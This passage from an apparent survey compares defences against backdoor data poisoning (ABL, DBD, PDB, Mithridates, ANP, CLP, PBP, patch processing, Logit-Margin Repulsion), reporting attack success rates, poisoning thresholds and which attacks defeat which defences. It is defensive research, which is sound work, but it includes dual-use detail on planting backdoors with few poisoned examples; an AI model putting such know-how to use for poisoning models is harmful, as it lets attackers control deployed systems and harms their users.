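A trainer with this much clean data could instead train normally and repair the network afterwards. Wei and colleagues compared PDB with this approach, using 5% of clean data. Average ASR was 52.31% after plain fine-tuning and 8.90% after the best of the five repair methods, compared with 0.88% for PDB. In a separate test, FT-SAM, an improved form of fine-tuning, kept accuracy one to two points higher than PDB did. It reduced ASR to between 1% and 4% for most attacks, but only to 31.54% for a strong version of Blended.

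### ABL, DBD and PDB against the same attacks

Wei and colleagues also compared PDB with other training-time defences on CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning, using a network closely related to ResNet-18. The attacks included BPP, which reduces the number of colour levels in an image. The table shows the ASR for each attack, with average clean accuracy in the last row.

| Attack | No defence | ABL | DBD | PDB |
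|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 88.74% | 0.00% | 2.11% | 0.38% |
| Blended | 99.61% | 0.00% | 99.99% | 0.70% |
| SIG | 97.09% | 0.00% | 95.58% | 0.06% |
| SSBA | 94.91% | 0.09% | 11.34% | 0.46% |
| WaNet | 85.50% | 95.20% | 9.93% | 0.92% |
| BPP | 99.34% | 99.93% | 99.98% | 1.90% |
| Trojan | 99.99% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0.58% |
| Average clean accuracy | 92.89% | 64.09% | 76.57% | 91.36% |

DBD did far worse here than in its original tests. Baoyuan Wu is an author of both papers, so bias against a rival method is unlikely to be the reason. For Blended, a more likely cause is the strength of the trigger. Huang and colleagues mixed the pattern in at 10%, and Wei and colleagues at 20%. The pattern covers the whole picture, so it survives cropping and appears in both variations of an image. If it is strong enough, SimCLR may use it to match them, and the poisoned images will then cluster even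 without labels.

SIG exploits a different weakness. It adds stripes to images of the target class without first disguising the images, so a striped aeroplane still has aeroplane features and a correct label. DBD's filter has no basis for rejecting it, and the last stage can then learn the stripes. Narcissus, whose trigger resembles the target class, might pass through the filter in the same way, but neither Huang and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues tested it. Neither explanation accounts for DBD's failure against Trojan, which uses a patch.

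DBD worked better than ABL against attacks with several target classes, where ABL does badly. Wei and colleagues tested four attacks in which every class had its own target. The average ASR was 79.94% without a defence, 43.74% with ABL, 13.41% with DBD and 2.81% with PDB, although the label shift complicates the PDB figure here too.

Huang and colleagues also designed an attack specifically against DBD. They gave the attacker the complete clean dataset and the network's design, and optimised a trigger covering the whole image so that poisoned images would cluster in a self-supervised network. The ASR was 99.70% without a defence and 1.02% with DBD. They suggest that a trigger fitted to one network loses its effect when the defender trains another from a different random start. They excluded other researchers' published backdoor attacks on self-supervised learning because, in their view, these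 require the attacker to control more than the data. Any such attack that succeeded by poisoning images alone would directly threaten DBD's first stage.

PDB's results varied little between datasets and networks. The average ASR was 0.01% on traffic signs and below 0.01% on Tiny ImageNet with ViT-B-16, a vision transformer. Wei and colleagues left DBD out of the ViT-B-16 test because they could not get satisfactory results from it. PDB was weakest on VGG19, an older design, at 1% poisoning, where the ASR averaged 3.84% and reached 8.30% for the SIG attack.

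The same experiments give training times, shown here as multiples of ordinary training.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | ABL | DBD | PDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18 | 919 seconds | 2.0 | 9.1 | 2.0 |
| Traffic signs, PreAct-ResNet18 | 801 seconds | 2.0 | 9.4 | 2.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ViT-B-16 | 2,938 seconds | 2.1 | 9.2 | 1.7 |

DBD's slowdown falls within Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's range. PDB took twice as long as ordinary training on two of the three datasets, although Wei and colleagues describe its running time as not much longer. Their formula gives 1.5 times, since showing 5,000 stamped images five times adds 25,000 images to an epoch of 50,000. The noisy copies would add another 25,000, which accounts for the difference. ABL also took twice as long as ordinary training in their tests, whereas Zhao and Wressnegger measured an increase of less than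 10%.

PDB assumes little about the attacker's trigger, but it requires the defender to control the training, hold clean data and control every use of the model. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) groups PDB with ABL as defences that assume a stronger defender in return for better performance.

### Training-time defences in forecasting

All these tests involve sorting images into classes. *TimeGuard*, published in May 2026, examines models that forecast several series of numbers (channels) at once, such as readings from many traffic sensors. An attacker overwrites short stretches of some channels with a trigger followed by a chosen pattern. Whenever the trigger appears in recent data, the trained model forecasts that pattern.

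The study adapted 13 existing defences to this task. On the PEMS03 traffic dataset, it measured the average error of ordinary forecasts (lower is better) and how far forecasts on triggered data were from the attacker's pattern (higher is better). One attack used a fixed random trigger, and the other, BackTime, generated a new trigger to suit the data.

| Defence | Ordinary error, fixed trigger | Distance from attacker's pattern, fixed trigger | Ordinary error, BackTime | Distance from attacker's pattern, BackTime |
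|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 17.8 | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| ABL | 19.6 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 14.5 |
| ESTI | 19.9 | 17.2 | 19.2 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 19.0 | 30.9 | 18.9 | 18.2 |
| PDB | 18.6 | 54.7 | 19.0 | 22.4 |
| TimeGuard | 17.9 | 104.7 | 18.0 | 39.3 |

ABL and ESTI, which both sort examples by loss, had almost no effect in forecasting, where the losses of clean and poisoned examples became similar within the first few epochs. The researchers suggest this happened because the model predicts continuous values instead of choosing a class, and because neighbouring training examples overlap in time, so one poisoned stretch affects many of them.

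PDB was the best of the existing training-phase defences, ahead of plain fine-tuning, but both needed clean data and made ordinary forecasts slightly worse. The comparison did not include DBD.

The study's own method, also called TimeGuard, needs no clean data. It evaluates each channel separately at each point in time, so a few poisoned channels do not make the whole example unusable. Training begins with a small pool of the most trustworthy pieces and gradually adds others. TimeGuard chooses them by their loss and their distance from other examples, which helps keep out groups of closely related poisoned stretches. The method relies on most channels being clean. In the main tests, the attacker poisoned 30% of the channels. An attacker who poisoned most of them would leave far fewer reliable pieces for the pool.

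## The engineering cost of changing a training pipeline

Anyone who adopts ABL, DBD or PDB has to write and maintain new training code, and comparisons of running time leave out that work. In 2023, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried to document it by noting which parts of a machine-learning pipeline each of seven defences changes. A pipeline is the software that prepares the data and trains, evaluates and deploys the model.

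### Seven defences and the code they change

Besides ABL and DBD, the list includes five quite different methods. FrieNDs adds noise to training images to disrupt clean-label poison. Incompatibility clustering splits a dataset into groups so that training on one does not help a network learn the others. RAB trains many models on noisy data to guarantee resistance to very small triggers. SCAn looks for anomalies in a model's internal signals, and UNICORN reconstructs possible triggers from a finished model.

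| Defence | Parts of the pipeline changed | Work added | New settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | Data processing, training, evaluation | Two-stage training; isolation that handles one image at a time | Loss threshold, isolation rate, split between early and late training |
| DBD | Data processing, training, evaluation | Unsupervised and semi-supervised stages with their own data processing | Settings for both stages, filter percentage, custom network designs |
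| FrieNDs | Data processing, training | A search for the largest tolerable noise on every training example | Noise type and size, starting epoch, search settings |
| Incompatibility clustering | Data processing, training, evaluation | A custom splitting algorithm, a vote on every example, retraining | Expansion and momentum factors, schedule, estimated poisoning rate |
| RAB | Data processing, training, evaluation | 1,000 models and a certification step | Size of the guarantee, noise, number of models |
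| SCAn | Use of the finished model | A five-step procedure that builds two statistical models | Number of steps, anomaly threshold |
| UNICORN | Data processing, evaluation | Two extra models, four objectives, 744 lines of code | Search length, settings for each objective, design of both models |

SCAn and UNICORN do not change the original training run, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov count both as changes to the pipeline. By the same standard, fine-tuning adds a step that someone has to build and maintain, although it can reuse most of the existing training code.

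The comparison shows where each defence requires work, but not how much. For example, it lists both RAB's 1,000 models and FrieNDs' noise search as changes to training.

Each new setting also needs a value, and a bad one can ruin the defence. When Wu and colleagues varied a single weight in neural attention distillation, a high value severely reduced clean accuracy and a low one left the Blended backdoor in place. An engineer who does not know the trigger would notice only the loss of accuracy.

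### Rented services and users' phones

Engineers can try out new code fairly easily while experimenting. It is harder to introduce in production, where data processing, training and deployment run as a fixed automatic sequence and changing one step can break the others.

Most rented fine-tuning services allow even fewer changes to training. OpenAI's reference page, *Methods*, lists three settings for supervised training: batch size, a learning-rate multiplier and the number of epochs. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes a console with similar settings: epochs, a learning-rate multiplier and adapter size, which controls how many extra weights the service trains. A customer cannot add ABL's reversed loss or DBD's unlabelled stage through either set of controls. OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning. It stopped accepting new customers on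 7 May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

Other services have become more flexible since 2023. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* describes a hosted service in which customers write their own loss function and training loop, while the company runs the computation. Customers can also download the trained weights, which makes a later repair possible. SiliconANGLE (2025) dates the service's general release to 12 December 2025.

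ABL's two-stage loss could probably run on Thinking Machines' Tinker. DBD would fit badly, because its first stage trains a whole feature extractor, while Tinker trains only a small set of weights added to an existing open-weight model. A defence that runs on Tinker may still not work. Zhang and colleagues found that ABL isolated no poisoned images when they trained only the last layers of a pretrained network. The early users Thinking Machines names are research groups at Princeton, Stanford, Berkeley and Redwood Research, so Tinker's flexibility may matter less to ordinary product teams.

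Federated learning pipelines are even harder to change. Users' phones each train on their own data and return only updated weights, which a server averages into a shared model. The training code must run on many kinds of phone with limited memory and power. Nobody has the complete dataset to rank by loss, as ABL does.

### Do organisations use these defences?

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conjectured that engineers outside major enterprises would not deploy a defence that needs substantial changes to the pipeline. These engineers had little reason to deploy one, since no backdoor attacks on production models were publicly known in 2023.

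Evidence since then is limited. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 cybersecurity conference. Respondents with a security background were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning. A machine learning background had no significant effect. However, one of the two tests only just missed significance (p = 0.056), and a survey of 12 people could easily miss a real effect.

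Kakkad and colleagues also cite an earlier interview study of 28 organisations, in which most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems. Neither result measures how many organisations use backdoor defences. The conjecture is plausible, but no recent survey seems to have tested it.

### The resistance point

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's method, Mithridates, changes only the training settings, not the code. Developers already search for hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and batch size, that give the best accuracy. Mithridates adds a second goal to this search: making the model harder to poison.

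The resistance point measures how hard a model is to poison. Finding it requires inserting a backdoor at increasing poisoning rates, training a model at each rate and plotting the attack success rate (ASR), A, against the poisoning rate, p. The curve starts low, climbs steeply and then levels off. The resistance point is the value of p at which the climb begins to slow, where d²A/dp² changes from positive to negative. In practice, it is taken to be the poisoning rate at which the ASR is halfway between its lowest and highest values.

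An engineer cannot know which backdoor an attacker will choose, so Mithridates tests a deliberately easy one, called the primitive sub-task. A random pattern covers 5% of the input, about 154 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, and is always paired with the same label. In text, the pattern is a long run of a token that never appears in ordinary writing. The engineer also checks that an unpoisoned model does not associate the pattern with the label by chance.

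Triggers that are smaller, better hidden or more complicated should take more examples to learn. If so, the resistance point for the easy backdoor is a lower bound for all the others. For a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary settings, that resistance point was 0.006%, or three of 50,000 images.

### Searching for resistant settings

The procedure begins with an ordinary search for accurate settings and a measurement of their resistance point. The engineer then poisons the data with the easy backdoor at twice that rate and searches again, this time for settings that keep clean accuracy high and the ASR low. Software that accepts only one goal can combine the two:

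score = α × clean accuracy − (1 − α) × ASR.

An engineer who would give up 3 points of clean accuracy to lower the ASR by 100 points sets α to 100/103, or about 0.97, so that the loss and the gain cancel out.

The search covers the optimiser, learning rate, momentum and batch size, along with simple ways to reduce memorisation of small groups of examples, such as randomly changing some labels. After the search, the engineer measures the new resistance point and trains the production model on the original data.

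Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained 99 models in the initial search and 360 in the search for resistance. Each CIFAR-10 model took them 8 to 10 minutes to train, so the second search would take 48 to 60 hours on one GPU, or five to seven hours on their nine. That is far more computation than a single DBD run, but the engineer can reuse the settings, whereas DBD slows every training run.

### What the settings gain and cost

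Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested Mithridates on four image tasks and one text task. The resistance points below are numbers of poisoned examples, converted from percentages.

| Task | Clean accuracy, before and after | Resistance point, before and after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (types of clothing) | 92.7%, 90.5% | 21, 72 | 3.4 times |
| CelebA (whether a face is smiling) | 92.8%, 91.4% | 50, 197 | 3.9 times |
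| CIFAR-10 | 89.3%, 86.5% | 3, 16 | 5.3 times |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 57.9%, 54.6% | 51, 128 | 2.5 times |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 70.2%, 68.9% | 10, 39 | 3.9 times |

The reported gain of three to five times is a fair summary for every task except ImageNet. The 1.3-point accuracy loss on RTE may be chance, since it amounts to about two examples in a test set of 166. Training on CIFAR-10 lasted only ten epochs and reached 89.3% accuracy, well below the roughly 94% that longer training achieves. Longer training also encourages memorisation, so a fully trained network might be easier to poison than these results suggest.

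With these settings, four more realistic backdoors on CIFAR-10 also needed 2.7 to 3.7 times as many poisoned images. A strengthened version of the clean-label attack Narcissus needed 33 images instead of 9, and a single-pixel trigger needed 294 instead of 97.

Larger gains in resistance reduce accuracy more. On CIFAR-10, raising the resistance point by a factor of 9.3 lowered accuracy by 14.8 points, and raising it by a factor of 104 lowered accuracy by 42.4 points, leaving a model that was wrong more often than right. Changing the network's design may sacrifice less accuracy. When the search on Fashion-MNIST could also adjust the layers, the resistance point rose by a factor of 6.9 and accuracy fell by 0.9 points.

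Settings that stop a network from learning a few poisoned images can also stop it from learning a few genuine but unusual ones, a loss that average accuracy hides. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat images from CIFAR-10, leaving 500, and found that the resistant settings lowered accuracy on cats. They suggest collecting more balanced data or adding fairness as another goal in the search for settings. A medical model could lose accuracy on a rare disease in the same way.

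### A fourfold increase from the attacker's side

Suppose a company trains on 100,000 images from its users and has a resistance point of 0.05%, or 50 images. A backdoor will probably work for an attacker who controls 100 images, because that is twice the resistance point. If new settings raise the resistance point fourfold, to 200 images, the same attacker controls only half that number. With a limit of 10 images per account, reaching the resistance point then takes 20 fake accounts instead of 5.

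An attacker somewhat below the resistance point may still succeed on some inputs, since the attack success rate at that point is already about half its maximum. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that even occasional misbehaviour can do harm, for example in a self-driving car. An attacker with 1,000 images is well past the resistance point under either group of settings.

### Is the easy backdoor really a lower bound?

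All four realistic backdoors needed more poisoned data than the easy one, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's measurements show that a trigger covering more than 5% of the image would need less. They call such large triggers pointless because an adversarial patch of similar size can fool an unpoisoned model. But they also say that adversarial patches require knowledge of the model or its data, which the attacker in their scenario may not have. A large trigger could still be well worth planting for an attacker without that knowledge.

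Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor in some simple models, even if the attacker has seen none of the training data. The example points in a random direction along which ordinary data barely extend, and it is large enough to force the model to fit it. It may therefore lie far outside the normal range of inputs, and the paper does not study whether a filter would catch it. Mithridates keeps its patterns within the normal range. Its easy backdoor is best understood as a demanding test that some attacks may still beat.

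### Attackers who can add more poison

The training-time defences in earlier sections were mostly tested at poisoning rates of 1% to 10%, which on CIFAR-10 means 500 to 5,000 images. Mithridates raised the resistance point on that dataset to 16 images for the easy backdoor and 294 for a single pixel, so all of those attacks would exceed it. Even the settings that lowered accuracy by 42.4 points raised it only to 312 images for the easy backdoor. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge that other defences can handle much more poison, and suggest using the same search to tune them.

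Making attacks harder may be more useful in federated learning, where an attacker has to compromise devices. With CIFAR-10 divided among 100 users, Mithridates raised the number of users an attacker had to compromise from 4 to 9, but lowered accuracy by 2.4 points.

Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, tested the idea against stronger attackers, who controlled the training on their own devices and adjusted it to suit the honest users' settings. They recommend a fairly high learning rate, small batches and ten local epochs per round, compared with two in most earlier studies. Each phone therefore does more work per round, though they found that the shared model often needed fewer rounds.

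With these settings and no other defence, the Chameleon attack's ASR fell from 72.3% to at most 12.3%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Clean accuracy fell by about four points. A3FL, which keeps adjusting its trigger as the shared model changes, was harder to stop. Even when the settings were combined with FoolsGold, an existing defence, A3FL's ASR fell only from 95.0% to 72.8% during the attack. After the attackers stopped taking part, the average ASR was 19.9%, compared with 65.0% under the original settings.

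## Adversarial Neuron Pruning and other repairs tied to an architecture

ABL, DBD, PDB and Mithridates all act before training ends, whereas a pruning defence removes the parts of the finished network that respond to the trigger. Min and colleagues objected that such methods depend on the architecture, which can mean several things. The published code may look for one type of layer, in which case an engineer can rewrite it. The method may also rely on behaviour that only one family of networks shows, or need information that only some networks store and that rewriting the code cannot recover for the others.

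### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation keeps the signals inside a network on a steady scale. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, and the output of each filter forms a channel. Training uses small batches of images, and for each channel the normalisation layer computes

y = γ × (x − μ)/σ + β,

where x is the incoming signal, μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the batch, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learns. The layer also keeps running averages of the mean and variance, and uses these once training is over.

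Many convolutional networks use batch normalisation. Vision transformers usually use layer normalisation instead, which computes a mean and variance from the features of a single input and stores neither.

### How Adversarial Neuron Pruning finds a backdoor

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) is based on a weakness that Wu and Wang (2021) found in backdoored networks. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, they changed every neuron's weights and bias by up to a fixed percentage, choosing the changes that most harmed performance on clean images. Under the same limit, backdoored networks made more mistakes than a clean network, mostly by predicting the attacker's target class, even though the images contained no trigger.

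Class imbalance did not explain why the BadNets network was easier to disrupt than the clean one. The attack had moved images into the target class, leaving it with 7,250 images and every other class with 4,750. Wu and Wang trained a clean network on an equally unbalanced dataset, and it was about as hard to disrupt as the ordinary clean network.

The paper's explanation is that a backdoor neuron outputs almost nothing on clean images, but a small change to its weights and bias can activate it. Suppose such a neuron receives a weighted input of 0.9 from a clean frog image and has a bias of −1. The sum is negative, so the neuron outputs zero, and the network scores the image 6 for "frog" and 3 for "aeroplane". If the weights grow by 40% and the bias shrinks by 40%, the neuron outputs 1.26 − 0.6, or 0.66. With a connection of strength 5 to "aeroplane", it raises that score by 3.3 to 6.3, and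 the network classifies the frog as an aeroplane. The attacker's patch has the same effect by raising the neuron's weighted input.

ANP then gives each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1, which multiplies its weights, and looks for the masks that minimise

α × L(m·w, b) + (1 − α) × max L((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b).

Here L is the loss on the clean images, w and b are the weights and biases, and δ and ξ are the changes, each between −ε and ε. The first term preserves ordinary accuracy. The second measures the loss under the most damaging changes, which ANP approximates with a single step before each update of the masks. Wu and Wang set α to 0.2 and ε to 0.4. After 2,000 updates, they removed every neuron whose mask was below 0.2.

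For example, suppose a network with the backdoor neuron in place has a loss of 0.10 on clean images and 2.50 under the worst changes. The objective is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 2.50, or 2.02. Removing the neuron might raise the ordinary loss to 0.15 but lower the worst-case loss to 0.40, reducing the objective to 0.35. Also removing a neuron that helps to recognise frogs might raise the two losses to 0.90 and 1.20, and the objective to 1.14. The search would therefore remove the backdoor neuron and keep the frog neuron.

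Batch normalisation interferes with this procedure. If ANP multiplies a neuron's weights and bias by 1.4, the normalisation layer that follows divides by a standard deviation that is also 1.4 times as large, so its output stays the same. Wu and Wang therefore change the normalisation layer's scale γ and shift β instead, and they adapt the masks in the same way.

### The original results and the clean data needed

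ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so ANP has few numbers to learn and needs little data. Wu and Wang tested it on CIFAR-10 with BadNets, Blended, SIG, the label-consistent attack and two versions of Dynamic. The table gives averages over these six attacks. Before repair, clean accuracy averaged 94.0% and the ASR 97.6%.

| Clean images | Clean accuracy, ANP | ASR, ANP | Clean accuracy, plain fine-tuning | ASR, plain fine-tuning |
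|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 93.5% | 1.9% | 87.1% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 92.5% | 1.2% | 90.5% | 12.4% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 2.1% | 88.9% | 43.6% |

With 500 images, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) brought the attack success rate below 1% for every attack except the label-consistent one, where the rate was 3.98%. With 50 images, ANP still removed most of the backdoors, but accuracy fell by more than six points. Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate with 500 images removed nearly as much of the backdoor but lowered accuracy by about seven points.

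ANP took 242 seconds, compared with 94 seconds for the same number of fine-tuning updates. A defender can save time by stopping early, since 100 updates worked almost as well as 2,000.

The settings need some care. Wu and Wang got good results against BadNets with α from 0.1 to 0.6 and ε from 0.2 to 0.7. But when they searched for the most damaging changes with ten steps instead of one, the ASR for Blended rose from 0.46% to 31.34%, because too many harmless neurons looked like backdoor neurons. On MobileNet-V2, a small network for phones, the search failed to converge at ε = 0.4, so they halved it. On ResNet-18, the ASR fell only after they had pruned about 5% of the neurons, but MobileNet-V2 lost a lot of accuracy beyond that point. A fixed mask threshold worked more consistently across networks than a fixed pruning percentage, with values between 0.2 and 0.5 working on all four convolutional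 networks they tried.

### Is the limit in the idea or the code?

Min and colleagues could not run the pruning defence ANP directly on a Swin Transformer, mainly because the published code handles only batch-normalisation layers. This version adapts Wu and Wang's equations, which describe a fully connected network, where every neuron receives signals from all those in the previous layer.

On a five-layer fully connected network that reads handwritten digits, ANP removed 560 of the 2,000 neurons and cut the ASR from 100% to 1.93%, although accuracy fell from 98.08% to 93.86%. *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Jiang and Yi, 2024) later confirmed that pruning does not need batch normalisation. It puts masks on the convolutional filters themselves and treats a fully connected layer as a convolution with one-pixel filters.

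How well ANP works still depends on the type of layer it prunes. In a small convolutional network for the same digits, Wu and Wang removed two neurons from a convolutional layer and got an ASR of 0.43% with 99.04% accuracy. When they pruned only the fully connected layer, they removed 150 neurons and got an ASR of 4.42%, and accuracy fell to 92.48%. They suspect that the neurons most closely tied to a simple trigger are in the early, convolutional layers.

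Transformers consist largely of fully connected layers, joined by attention, which lets each part of an image use information from the others. A defender could apply ANP's masks to those layers or to the scales in layer normalisation, but the digit experiments suggest that pruning might reduce accuracy more than it does on a ResNet. The defender would also have to choose new values for ε and the threshold without knowing the trigger.

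### Pruning with no data at all

*Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to prune a network using only its weights. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio of a change in its output to the change in input that caused it. A trigger is a small change to an image that has a large effect, so a channel that detects it should have an unusually high constant.

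The exact constant is hard to calculate, but a channel's own weights and those of the earlier layers give an upper bound:

bound for channel k = σ(W_k) × σ(W of layer 1) × … × σ(W of the previous layer),

where σ is the spectral norm, the most that a set of weights can stretch its input. All channels in a layer share the terms for earlier layers, so the method, Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning (CLP), only has to compare σ(W_k). It removes every channel that lies more than u standard deviations above the layer's mean. If the mean is 1.0, the standard deviation 0.2 and u is 3, then any channel above 1.6 goes.

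After training, batch normalisation just multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another. CLP therefore merges each convolution with the normalisation layer after it and scores the combined weights.

On CIFAR-10, CLP cut the average ASR over seven attacks from 98.72% to 2.81% and lowered accuracy by 0.67 points. It took 2.87 seconds on a CPU, whereas fine-tuning on 500 images took 12.35 seconds on a GPU. The difficulty of choosing u limits a method that otherwise seems ideal for someone who downloads a model and has no trusted images. Values of 3 to 4 worked fairly well across several convolutional networks, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9, which failed on the others. A defender with no data cannot measure how much a given value reduces accuracy.

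Both pruning methods did much worse in later tests. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models*, ran them on CIFAR-10 with BackdoorBench's default settings, including a poisoning rate of 10%. Their own method, OTBR, also needs no data. It trains the network to do badly on random noise, prunes the neurons whose weights change most, and blends the pruned network with the original to recover accuracy. The table shows the ASR.

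| Attack | No defence | ANP | CLP | OTBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.03% | 5.91% | 77.50% | 1.08% |
| Blended | 99.92% | 84.90% | 99.74% | 1.64% |
| Dynamic | 98.26% | 1.32% | 2.17% | 0.37% |

Both older methods had brought Blended's attack success rate (ASR) below 2% in their inventors' tests. Min and colleagues also found that ANP failed almost completely against the label-consistent attack at 0.5% poisoning, with an ASR of 98.17%. OTBR did better on all three attacks here, although it lowered accuracy by four points on Dynamic.

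The network may explain part of CLP's failure. Lin and colleagues used PreAct-ResNet18, which places normalisation before each convolution. The output of some convolutions therefore goes through an addition before it reaches the next normalisation layer, so CLP can't merge the convolution and normalisation into a single step. But CLP handled the Dynamic attack well on the same network, so the attack must matter too.

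Zheng and colleagues tested CLP only on convolutional networks, and it is harder to adapt to transformers than ANP is. Attention multiplies signals that all depend on the image, so its output is not a fixed weighted sum of its input. The product of weight norms therefore no longer gives a valid bound, and adapting CLP to transformers would require new mathematics as well as new code.

### Batch statistics as a trace of the poison

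*PBP* uses batch normalisation differently. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) designed it for malware classifiers, which label programs as harmful or harmless based on a list of their features. The attacker wants harmful programs that carry the trigger to be labelled harmless. In the backdoored classifiers the researchers examined, the trigger shifted the distribution of signals in certain neurons, and the shift grew from layer to layer.

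The running means and variances in a batch-normalisation layer come from the whole training set, including the poisoned examples. PBP tries to use this record to find the neurons involved. It trains a new network on clean data with the loss

L = cross-entropy + α × (difference in means + difference in variances, summed over layers),

which rewards the new network for classifying programs correctly and for matching the old network's statistics. PBP marks the weights with the largest gradients, on the theory that these do most to recreate the backdoor.

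PBP then discards the new network and returns to the old one. It adds a little random noise to the old weights and fine-tunes them on clean data. In alternate rounds, it reverses the direction of the update for the marked weights, which pushes them away from their backdoored values. Doing this in every round would damage ordinary accuracy too much.

Nguyen and colleagues set aside 10% of the training data for the repair and tried poisoning rates from 0.5% to 5%. On EMBER, a collection of Windows programs, PBP reduced the attack success rate from about 99% to between 15% and 18%, while five fine-tuning methods, including Feature Shift Tuning, left it above 99%. On a set of Android apps, PBP left a rate of between 0.9% and 13.3%. Nguyen and colleagues say PBP reduces the rate to almost 0%, but that is true only of the best of these results.

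Accuracy on EMBER fell from about 99.0% to 96.5%. On the 200,000 test programs, that is an increase from roughly 2,000 mistakes to 7,000, which a company that scans millions of files would notice.

A network with layer normalisation has no stored averages for PBP to match. It is unclear how much this matters, because the paper's text describes matching stored statistics, but its formula compares the two networks' means and variances on the same batch of clean data. An engineer could calculate those for any network, but clean data do not contain the trigger, so they should reflect the backdoor less than averages that include poisoned examples.

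### Patch processing for vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. In *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022) based a defence on how these networks respond when patches are removed or rearranged.

Removing almost half of each image only slightly reduced a transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, while removing much less sharply reduced the success rate of a BadNets trigger. When the trigger was spread over the whole image, shuffling the patches greatly reduced clean accuracy, because the objects no longer made sense, but the trigger still worked. In both cases, the gap between clean accuracy and attack success rate was smaller for convolutional networks.

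The defence makes several copies of each incoming image, some with patches removed and some with patches shuffled, and counts how often the predicted label changes. It compares these counts with those for a small set of clean images. An image is suspicious if its label changes unusually often when patches are removed, or unusually rarely when they are shuffled. Doan and colleagues set these limits at the 90th and 10th percentiles of the clean counts, respectively.

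Suppose the defender makes ten copies of each image with patches removed and ten with patches shuffled. The label of a typical clean frog image might change in one of the copies with patches removed and eight of the shuffled copies. The defence would flag a frog image with a small trigger patch, because its label might change six times when patches are removed, as some copies lose the trigger. It would also flag a frog image with a pattern blended across the whole image, because the model might still classify all ten shuffled copies as "aeroplane".

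The table compares ViT, the original vision transformer, with ResNet-18. ReFool is an attack that adds a faint reflection to the whole image.

| Attack and dataset | Triggered images caught, ViT | Clean images wrongly flagged, ViT | Triggered images caught, ResNet-18 | Clean images wrongly flagged, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 0.5% | 88.8% | 10.7% |
| BadNets, traffic signs | 94.9% | 1.2% | 93.8% | 10.0% |
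| BadNets, Tiny ImageNet | 95.8% | 35.3% | 99.0% | 43.5% |
| ReFool, CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 16.8% | 48.9% | 10.7% |
| ReFool, traffic signs | 84.1% | 4.4% | 80.2% | 3.4% |
| ReFool, Tiny ImageNet | 90.9% | 12.3% | 12.0% | 4.0% |

The code runs on either kind of network, but the results are more reliable on transformers. Doan and colleagues state that it wrongly flags less than 3% of clean images, but even on transformers this holds only for some datasets. With BadNets on Tiny ImageNet, it flagged a third of clean images, which would be too many for most services.

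Patch processing also leaves the backdoor in the weights, so the operator has to screen every image for as long as the model is in use. With ten copies of each kind, that would mean 20 extra predictions per image. A trainer can avoid this by screening the training set instead. Doan and colleagues trained a network for 50 epochs, removed every suspicious training image and trained again. For a patch attack on CIFAR-10, the ASR fell to 10.01% on ViT, which is what a clean network would score if the count includes images from the target class. ViT kept its accuracy, but ResNet-18 lost about 4.5 points because the filter removed more of its clean images.

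### Logit-Margin Repulsion

Yang, Xu and colleagues claim that their method, Logit-Margin Repulsion (LMR), does not depend on either family. They presented it in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2026. LMR works on logits, the scores that a classifier gives to each class before it turns them into probabilities.

LMR first looks for the attacker's target class. It trains a copy of the network to do badly on clean images until its accuracy is close to chance. The copy loses its ordinary knowledge faster than the backdoor, so the class it still tends to predict is probably the target. This identified the right class in every test Yang and colleagues ran, on both convolutional networks and transformers.

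The first stage of the repair then trains the original network on clean images from the other classes. If c is the suspected class, y the true class and z the logits, the loss adds three parts:

- ordinary cross-entropy, which ignores images of class c;
- max(0, z_c − highest other logit + 3), which penalises the network unless class c trails the leading class by at least 3;
- 0.25 × max(0, highest wrong logit − z_y + 0.5), which keeps the true class ahead of its rivals.

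Suppose a clean image of a frog scores 8 for "frog" and 6 for "aeroplane", the suspected class. The second part is then 6 − 8 + 3 = 1, and training pushes the scores apart until the gap reaches 3. A trigger then has to raise the aeroplane score further to change the prediction.

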